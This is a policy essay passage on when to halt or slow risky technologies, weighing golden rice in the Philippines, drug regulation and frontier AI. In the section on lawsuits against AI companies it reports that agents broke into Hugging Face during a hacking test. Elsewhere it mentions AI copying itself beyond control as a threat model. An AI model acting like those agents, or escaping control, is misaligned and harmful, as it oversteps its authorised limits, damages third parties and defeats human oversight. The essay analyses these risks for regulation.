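Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Society learns about this risk just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes a future one seem a little less likely. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and extend the technology to others as confidence grows.

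In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't abandon it, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of disaster is still about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

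Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years of delay lose relatively little. The result reverses for sectors where the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

Nobody should take 40 years as a recommendation, because Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the inputs and got their 20 percent figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers. Their more durable finding is that adoption should start slowly if a disaster would be large and hard to undo and time alone brings knowledge.

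Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 5 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if p, the chance that AI is harmful, is below 20 percent. But if full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then abandon it, the expected net benefit over both periods is 2 − 6p. Adoption is then worthwhile up to a 33 percent chance of harm, because any damage would last only one period.

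Gans compares four situations with one in which nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people discover harm | If they can abandon AI later | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt some to learn |
| By waiting or laboratory work | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

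The two models give the same result in the case Acemoglu and Lensman studied, where adoption is hard to undo and people can learn about the technology without adopting it. Gans thinks this case is less common than they do. He argues that laboratory work suits products such as drugs, which have similar effects inside and outside a trial, but not technologies that change how people behave. A chatbot might discourage students by making homework pointless and later help them by giving each one a tutor, and a short experiment could miss both effects.

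Neither side can be right about AI in general, because different harms are discovered in different ways. Only wide use will show whether nurses stop checking a model's answers. Experts can test in private whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and the alternative is to learn from an attack. Gans writes mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity. His argument for speed is much more convincing for the risk with nurses than for the risk of a biological weapon, because it depends on early harm being small enough to survive and visible enough for someone to act on.

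### Seed, hosted models and published weights

Both models depend on reversibility. A release is reversible if the people responsible can later return things to roughly where they would have been without it, and can do so without too great a sacrifice. This requires them to stop further use and repair the harm already done, and sometimes they can do only one of these.

The release of golden rice is partly reversible. PhilRice could stop distributing seed as soon as the court ordered it, and it knew who had received the rice in its pilot. Seed that farmers swapped and pollen that drifted are harder to trace, though farmers can identify the plants to remove by their yellow grain. A determined government could probably eliminate most of the rice within several seasons, but it couldn't promise to find every plant, which may be what matters to an organic farmer.

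A hosted AI model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can switch it off in minutes. This stops further use almost completely, but it doesn't recall a weapon design that somebody has already saved or repair a hospital system that the model has damaged. Customers may also have come to depend on the model. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might find it impossible to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

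Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission, remove its safeguards and share copies. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Publication has benefits, including research that outsiders could not do on a hosted model. But a developer who regrets publishing can only hope that better defences make the old model less dangerous.

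Reversibility reduces H in the formula. Suppose the developer of the invented AI model would notice an attack in progress and prevent nine-tenths of the deaths by cutting off access. H then falls from 10 million to 1 million, and the acceptable probability rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. For published weights, it stays at 0.1 percent. The higher figure applies only if the developer monitors for attacks, which is a good reason for the Philippine judges' interest in monitoring.

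Hosting a model first also keeps an option open, since a developer can publish the weights after a year of hosted use but can't withdraw them once they are published. Hosting gives people most of what Gans wants from early adoption without the permanence that worries Acemoglu and Lensman.

Withholding golden rice can also do permanent harm, because a child who goes blind during a ban stays blind after the government lifts it. Option value concerns decisions that people can't take back, and a ban is easier to reverse than a release of seed. But the judges looked for irreversible harm only from release, and a full account also has to include the blindness from withholding the rice.

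### The argument from ruin

Some people think calculations like these are a mistake when the possible harm is bad enough. The fullest version of this view is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by the probability theorist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors.

Taleb and his co-authors begin with a gambler who keeps playing. If each round carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, a single round looks reasonable. After 10,000 rounds the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 percent. Ruin differs from an ordinary loss because the gambler can't play on and recover. For humanity, ruin would mean extinction or the collapse of life on a planetary scale. Taleb and his co-authors treat that harm as infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, exceeds any benefit.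 In the formula, H is infinite and the threshold is zero.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" limits its rule to harm that could spread through a whole connected system and that nobody could reverse. In those cases, the people proposing an activity must show with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but the paper argues that its effects stay local when nuclear power is used on a small scale, so governments can weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. The rule doesn't cover crossing the road either, because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to other people.

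They argue that modified crops meet this description because the crops can breed with wild relatives and farmers plant the same few varieties over enormous areas. Traditional breeders make small changes in many places, so a harmful variety tends to die out locally, whereas engineers can put a new gene into much of the world's food before anyone has seen its long-term effects. The paper compares using such crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. It adds that ordinary vitamin fortification is an alternative to golden rice that carries no such risk.

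There is a good argument for taking the risk of ruin seriously, but the argument that golden rice poses such a risk is weak. A 2016 essay in the magazine Reason, as excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016), complained that Taleb and his co-authors "just assume" that growing modified crops leads to ruin and then predict an apocalypse. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' group, called the reasoning mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and "biologically naive". Parrott Lab, a crop laboratory at the University of Georgia, replied that plant diseases able to thrive everywhere on earth are rare, if they exist at all, so even a widely planted crop would be unlikely to fail everywhere at once.

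Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, objected that "genetically modified organism" is not a meaningful category of risk. Engineers change crops for very different purposes. The concern about vast fields of identical plants applies just as well to a conventional variety.

Judging whether rice could cause ruin requires knowledge of rice. Taleb and his co-authors anticipated the objection that they aren't biologists, and replied that nobody asks a probability theorist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. Gelman (2015), a statistician generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked the point. But roulette differs from rice in that anyone can see the possible outcomes by looking at the wheel.

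Treating ruin as infinite harm also raises Sunstein's objection again, because a withheld technology might have prevented ruin. With infinite harm on both sides, the formula gives no answer. Taleb and his co-authors avoid this problem by saying that some risks are practically zero, because nature has survived trillions of small variations. That is sensible, but somebody must still judge whether a given risk is "genuine" or practically zero. For GR2E, that judgment depends on the evidence about its proteins, pollen and seeds, even if the harm from ruin is treated as infinite.

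The paper's argument fits AI better than it fits golden rice, though the paper doesn't apply it to AI. A frontier model has several of the features the paper lists: engineers design the training from the top down, millions of people may use copies of the same model, and the copies share the same faults. People have also described specific ways an AI system could do harm on a global scale, by helping someone engineer a pandemic or by copying itself beyond anyone's control while pursuing goals of its own. They may be wrong about how likely these are. Nobody has proposed a comparable way for golden rice to cause human extinction.

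This doesn't mean the threshold for AI should be zero. Most models come nowhere near being able to end civilisation, and a future one that could might also help people survive some other catastrophe. It is better to make H very large than infinite. For a model that could save 10,000 lives or kill everybody, the acceptable probability was about 1 in 800,000. If the model could instead save 60 million lives, as many as the world loses in a year, it would be about 0.7 percent, and counting a trillion people who might live in the future would lower that to about 0.006 percent. People can argue about which of these figures is right, but an infinite H would make the acceptable probability zero however many lives the model could save. Developers would then have no reason to make a model less risky unless they could remove the risk altogether.

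The gambler's arithmetic still holds without the infinity, and it is the most useful part of the paper for AI policy. A 0.1 percent chance of disaster may be acceptable for one model, but if developers release 100 such models, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent. Regulators therefore need to consider how many risks of this size to accept, as well as whether each one is worth taking.

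### If others go ahead anyway

A developer might accept all of this and still say that holding back is pointless, because a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month. Countries make the same argument about each other.

Suppose rivals would cause a share h of the harm anyway and supply a share g of the benefit. One developer's restraint then avoids only (1 − h)H and gives up only (1 − g)B, so the threshold becomes (1 − g)B/((1 − g)B + (1 − h)H). If h and g are equal, the factors (1 − h) and (1 − g) cancel and the threshold doesn't move. A rival who would create the same danger would usually supply the same medical advice too, so restraint prevents less harm, but the public also loses less. The objection works only if rivals would replace more of the harm than of the benefit.

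A careful developer might expect its rivals' models to be just as dangerous and less useful. If it fell behind, it might also lose the influence to make the whole industry safer. Governments have a similar worry about military power, since a country that stops developing AI isn't protected by the benefits its rival gets from it.

More often, though, the difference arises because each company counts only its own benefit. A company that holds back loses its sales no matter who serves the customers instead, so g is zero from its point of view. If it values those sales as highly as 10,000 lives, and its restraint would avoid only 1 percent of the danger, its threshold is about 9 percent. It will release a model with a 1 percent chance of killing 10 million people, and so will every company in the same position, although the acceptable risk for all of them together is 0.1 percent. Acemoglu and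 Lensman reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They argue that firms adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage they might do, and that governments can help by taxing its use or temporarily barring it from the most dangerous sectors.

If farmers in Bangladesh grow golden rice, Filipino children get neither the vitamin A nor the supposed danger. The Philippine court could therefore prevent nearly all of the domestic risk by itself, though it would also prevent nearly all of the domestic benefit. No court has that power over AI, because a virus designed with a foreign model can cross the border.

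Those who favour an international agreement reply that h can be lowered. They argue that it is high because nobody has agreed to stop, and that each developer's restraint would avoid much more harm if the others were bound to hold back too. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems included this condition. In the passage that Gans quotes, the pause was to be "public and verifiable" and cover "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange one quickly.

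Verifying compliance is the hard part. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer, helped by substitutes and by limits on trade with countries that stayed out. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. AI lies between the two. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count, but AI has no harmless substitute, and software improvements keep reducing the number of chips needed.

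An agreement could help even if some companies didn't join. Suppose the invented AI model has a 0.5 percent chance of disaster. If rivals would do 90 percent of the harm anyway, a company that counts its own lost sales has a threshold of about 1 percent, so it releases the model. If an agreement reduced the rivals' share to 50 percent, the threshold would drop to 0.2 percent, and the company would have reason to wait.

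## Who decides, and what ends the wait

How much is lost by waiting depends on how long the wait lasts. The golden rice judges barred commercial growing until government agencies submit "proof of safety", but they named no test, threshold or deadline. As far as is publicly known, the ban was still in force in early December 2026. It had then lasted more than two and a half years, almost as long as the permit it replaced.

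An exit condition is what someone must show before people may use a halted technology again. "Proof of safety" is an exit condition, but it is so vague that whether the halt ends depends almost entirely on who interprets the phrase.

### What the order left out

In the same decision, *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038*, the Philippine Court of Appeals cited a stricter rule for a continuing mandamus, the writ that makes officials perform a duty under a court's supervision. The writ must have "clear and judicially verifiable parameters" for when it will end, and these should rest on empirical proof and reasonable scientific grounds. The ban on growing the crops is technically a separate order, so the judges may not have broken this rule, but the reasons for the rule apply equally to a ban.

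Philippine procedure also provides a way to close a mandamus. The agencies file periodic reports, the petitioners may comment, and the court checks compliance itself or has someone else do it. Once the agencies have done everything the judgment requires, the court records it as satisfied. None of the eight orders set a date for the first report.

On a literal reading of the order, the ban ends when the agencies "submit" their proof. The order doesn't specify who should receive it or whether anyone has to accept it, so the Bureau of Plant Industry could submit its 2021 assessment of golden rice. The judges presumably wanted something better, since they had found the existing safeguards inadequate, but they didn't specify how much better. Justice Bruselas had criticised the regulators for a similar omission, telling a witness that their practice of pausing review deadlines should have been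 in "clear legal language".

The petitioners had also asked for a temporary protection order in 2022, according to Palasan Law's *SC issues Writ of Kalikasan on genetically modified rice and eggplant products*. The judges declared that request moot when they ruled on the case. Farmers therefore went straight from being allowed to grow the rice to an indefinite ban.

PhilRice appealed. It asked the Supreme Court for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, as Arcalas (2024), in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*, reported that November. Either could have suspended the ban during the appeal. But in December 2025 the US Department of Agriculture reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and that the ban still applied, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to support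 the two crops had stopped as well. There has been no public sign of a ruling since. (Davao Today referred in June 2026 to "Supreme Court rulings" on golden rice, but the findings it described are those of the Court of Appeals.)

### The narrower ruling of August 2024

On 15 August 2024 the Court of Appeals struck out its eighth order, which had frozen every application involving a genetically modified organism. It left the rest of the decision in place.

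News reports disagree about who requested the change. BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov't motion* attributes the motion to the government departments and the developers. According to the Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs*, the petitioners filed it on 2 May and the government's lawyers shared their concern. An official said in Genetic Literacy Project's *Breaking news on Golden Rice* (2024) that the Department of Agriculture had filed its own motion by mid-May.

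Both sides had reason to want the change, whoever filed for it. The Philippines imports modified yellow corn and soya meal for its livestock, and feed makes up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of producing pork, poultry and eggs. Even Teodoro Mendoza, who had testified against golden rice, told BusinessWorld that the livestock industry would die if the eighth order stood. Greenpeace took a harder line and said the dependence on imports showed that modified crops grown at home had failed.

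The judges instead explained that they had considered only golden rice and Bt eggplant, and that other applicants had no chance to be heard. That is a good reason, but it let the court correct its most burdensome order without weighing any burdens.

The change also weakened the court's order on monitoring. The agencies still have to submit their plans for monitoring and better risk assessment, but other crops no longer have to wait for those plans.

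### A second modified rice

PhilRice says it applied in October 2025 to grow a different modified rice commercially and received a permit on 27 April 2026. This rice, HIZ039, carries genes from rice and a wild apple that raise the iron and zinc in the grain. Its developers hope it will supply 30 to 50 percent of the iron and zinc that preschool children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. They still have to register varieties, get the rice to farmers and evaluate its effect on nutrition.

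The case of HIZ039, a rice high in iron and zinc, is unusually close to that of golden rice. PhilRice and IRRI developed both, and both are meant to treat a deficiency through a staple food. According to ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026), the bureau approved HIZ039 under the 2021 circular. The Court of Appeals had already found that circular's monitoring provisions too vague.

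MASIPAG objected to the approval on those grounds. It asked the government to suspend planting at once, publish all the biosafety documents and strengthen its policies before releasing any new modified organism. It also argued that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, and called for social and economic reform rather than "techno-fixes". One of its officers warned that corporations would own the seed and trap farmers in debt. That concern doesn't apply well to HIZ039, which is owned by PhilRice, a public institute.

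The ruling therefore stopped two crops but left in place the system that approved them. By February 2025, Filipino farmers were growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares under the same agencies that the court had found were not really monitoring crops. If poor monitoring makes a crop too dangerous to grow, the corn is a much bigger problem than golden rice, which had reached 117 hectares. Whether farmers may grow a crop now depends partly on whether somebody sued over it, which is a poor guide to its risk.

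The ruling might still affect HIZ039, because MASIPAG could bring a similar case against it, and PhilRice has now been warned. Regulators also met for three days in November 2025 to revise their risk assessment form, according to ISAAA's *Philippine Regulators Work on Refining Risk Assessment Report* (2025). The court had asked for stronger risk assessment, but ISAAA doesn't connect the meeting with the ruling, and a better form wouldn't provide field inspectors.

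### What courts do well

Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023) quotes an opponent of golden rice who said the writ had given them courage "because the Supreme Court listened to us". Opponents had good reason to take their case elsewhere. Their 2021 appeal had gone to the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department included both the bureau that issued the permits and PhilRice, the institute that developed the rice. PhilRice later argued that the secretary's decision was final because the opponents hadn't appealed it further. The Inquirer reported that the Court of Appeals thought it "unreasonable" to make them exhaust administrative remedies before going to court.

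Courts can also make officials answer questions. Opponents had been writing to the bureau since 2017, but the weakness of its monitoring became clear only when judges questioned its staff under oath. An agency can acknowledge a letter and carry on as before, but a judge will usually ask again if a witness avoids a question. Petitioners also pay no filing fee for the writ.

### What they do badly

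Vistan (2025) criticises the Supreme Court's earlier handling of the Bt eggplant trials, which was the model for much of the golden rice decision. He argues that the justices strayed into making policy by applying their own version of the precautionary principle in a country with no specific legislation on genetically modified organisms. He also objects, much as the plant scientist Ricardo Lantican did, that the justices seemed to question modified organisms in general. The lack of legislation partly explains why they made policy, since departments wrote the rules and Congress had never said how much risk it would accept, but it doesn't make judges any better able to fill the gap.

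Golden rice spent more than four years under review between its first application and its commercial permit. The judges heard witnesses over two months, then had to choose between experts the two sides had picked. Lawsuits also leave out people who aren't parties, as the judges conceded when they withdrew the eighth order.

Courts can handle conflicting experts better by appointing independent scientists to review the evidence. In 1992 the FDA took silicone breast implants off the general market because their makers hadn't shown they were safe, not because anyone had shown that they caused disease. Thousands of women sued, and juries awarded some of them millions of dollars. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge coordinating the cases, appointed four independent scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link between the implants and the immune diseases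 in question. The golden rice judges could have asked for a similar review of GR2E, which would have been more useful to them than hearing that experts disagreed.

Philippine law suggests how to divide the work between courts and expert bodies. When the judges discussed the mandamus, they quoted a Supreme Court rule that a court may order officials to perform a discretionary duty but may not dictate the result. Under this rule, a court could order the bureau to monitor golden rice and reassess it by a certain date, and leave the scientific decision to an expert body. The judges followed the rule for monitoring but not for the ban.

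### Workshops for judges

Biotechnology advocates have meanwhile been teaching judges about modified crops. On 25 September 2025, ISAAA and Bayer CropScience, which sells modified seed, held a workshop for more than 100 judges, academics and regulators. According to ISAAA, participants called for a "calibrated, risk-based" use of the precautionary principle and for fewer judicial bottlenecks. A second workshop followed on 30 September and 1 October 2026, this time with the industry group CropLife Philippines. Members of the judiciary attended, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, and participants visited a seed plant in Tarlac.

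An earlier forum took place in July 2023, while the golden rice case was before the Court of Appeals. SEARCA (2023), a regional centre for agricultural research, organised it with ISAAA, the US Department of Agriculture, the Philippine Judicial Academy and an association of law schools.

Judges who rule on rice genetics should learn some genetics, but these teachers had an interest in the outcome. ISAAA was a party to the Bt eggplant case that the Supreme Court dismissed in 2016. Reynante Ordonio, who spoke in 2026 about the iron and zinc rice, had testified for PhilRice in the golden rice case, which was apparently still on appeal when he spoke. None of the first day's five talks, as ISAAA describes them, presented the critics' case.

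This doesn't show that anyone influenced a ruling. But a farmer who lost in the Supreme Court after such a workshop could reasonably wonder whether it affected the ruling, having gone to court to be heard by someone independent of the developers. The Judicial Academy could avoid most of the problem by paying for the training itself and letting both sides propose speakers.

### How drug regulators set deadlines

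Drug regulators have had much longer to work out how a wait should end. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months and on urgent ones within six. If the FDA refuses a drug, it has to list the deficiencies. If it halts a clinical trial, it must explain why in writing within 30 days, and once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply.

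A missed FDA deadline no longer allows a company to sell a new drug in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling one after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the agency gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, an application for the sedative thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe. She found the safety data poor and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. The golden rice judges were right to want written rules on pausing the deadline, and Kelsey's experience shows why a reviewer needs to be able to pause it.

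Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to show that a drug works, and the FDA to explicitly approve it, before it could be sold. Agencies have since added faster routes for serious diseases. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if it then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The European version must be renewed every year, whereas Philippine permits for commercial growing no longer expire.

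These routes work badly if the follow-up is slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirming trial showed in 2019 that the drug didn't work, but it stayed on sale until 2023. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require companies to start confirming trials before approval.

### Evidence on drug delay

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure what the 1962 law cost, in "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973). He used figures from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and found that they had introduced fewer than half that many. He also found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market. He estimated that the overall loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

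Other things were changing too, so in 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced similar scientific problems but looser rules. In the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, American regulation accounts for roughly the remaining factor of two, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

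In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA committed to meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs the agency approved in this period and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Reviews got faster mostly because the agency had more staff, so this is better evidence for hiring reviewers than for making reviews less thorough.

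Deadlines also carry risks. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. But a hurried reviewer may well approve something they would have rejected after another month of reading, and a regulator of AI models would face the same pressure if it had 30 days and too few staff.

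### AI companies in court

Opponents of frontier AI have begun to use the courts too. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

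Four days later California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. An August investigation by the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Foreseeability is a familiar idea in liability law, and such a claim normally leads to a payment, an order to improve the safeguards, or both.

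| | Writ of kalikasan (golden rice) | Public Citizen and others | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Public bodies and officials | Five AI developers | One AI developer |
| Legal basis | Constitutional right to a healthy environment | Laws against unfair business practices | Foreseeable harm from inadequate safeguards |
| Harm | Threatened | Threatened | Already done |
| Remedy | Ban, revoked permit, supervised monitoring | Ban on further development | Normally money or better safeguards |

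Public Citizen's case is the closer of the two to golden rice, but it is harder to bring under American law. Under California's main law on unfair business practices, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may qualify. Philippine groups can seek a writ of kalikasan on behalf of people who haven't lost anything yet.

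Doubt about safety also counts for less. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. That rule applies in federal courts, but California's courts also consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer. Some of them decide whether a practice is "unfair" by weighing its harm against its usefulness. A judge who took that approach would have to consider the benefits of frontier AI, a step the golden rice judges skipped for the rice.

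Nonprofits such as Public Citizen can quote the defendants' own warnings about AI, an advantage that MASIPAG lacked. PhilRice always insisted that its rice was safe, so MASIPAG needed experts to contradict it. The companies will answer that a warning about what AI might do one day isn't an admission that building the next model is unfair to anyone. Their leaders have also said that development should continue, with precautions.

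California has a simpler task because the break-in has already happened, so the state doesn't need to predict a catastrophe. It would have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI should have foreseen it. If it wins, other developers will have a reason to contain their tests, but nobody will have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

An order to stop developing advanced AI would need a condition for ending it as much as the golden rice ban does. Neither case against the AI companies involves a permit to restore or an agency whose approval would settle the matter, so the judge would have to invent a condition or keep deciding personally which models are too advanced.

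### Terms that could end a halt

A usable exit condition has to name a test that the product could pass or fail. For golden rice, "proof of safety" could mean that no more than a set amount of the new gene turns up in neighbouring fields and that an independent laboratory repeats the main protein and composition tests. Both sides should know the passing score before anyone collects the data. Otherwise the developer can call any result a success and the critics can ask for another study. Later requirements should be allowed only in response to new evidence of harm.

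Somebody also has to judge the results. The agencies that the court told to submit proof had already decided the rice was safe, so repeating that finding would change little. The judges who heard the witnesses may no longer be available, since they were signing as the "Former Fourth Division" by August 2024. A small scientific panel that neither the developer nor its opponents control would be better, with a court checking only whether the panel followed its instructions.

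The panel needs a deadline and a rule, set in advance, for what happens if it misses the deadline. If the ban lapses automatically, an understaffed panel may let something dangerous through, but if the ban continues automatically, opponents gain from every delay. Which mistake is worse depends on the product, for the same reason that the acceptable probability of harm does. For a crop like golden rice, the ban could lapse after a year unless the panel gave written reasons for extending it and listed the missing evidence. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the ban should continue, but the developer should be able to make the panel explain itself to a court.

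Passing the test need not mean unlimited release, because a small trial can miss rare harms. Suppose that golden rice made one person in 10,000 seriously ill. The pilot programme had reached 1,305 households by the end of 2023, or about 6,500 people if each had five members. The chance of at least one case among them would be about 48 percent. With 6,000 households, it would be 95 percent. A sensible second stage would therefore be about five times the size of the pilot, followed by a larger one if nothing went wrong. If the illness were already common, researchers would also need to compare these people with a similar group who didn't eat the rice.

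This only works if someone is monitoring, so permission to release has to include a duty to monitor and should end if nobody does. The FDA allowed silicone breast implants back on the general market in 2006, on condition that each of the two makers followed about 40,000 women for ten years. Many of the women soon dropped out. In 2019 the agency sent one of those makers a warning letter about a later study that had also lost track of too many patients, but the company's implants stayed on sale.
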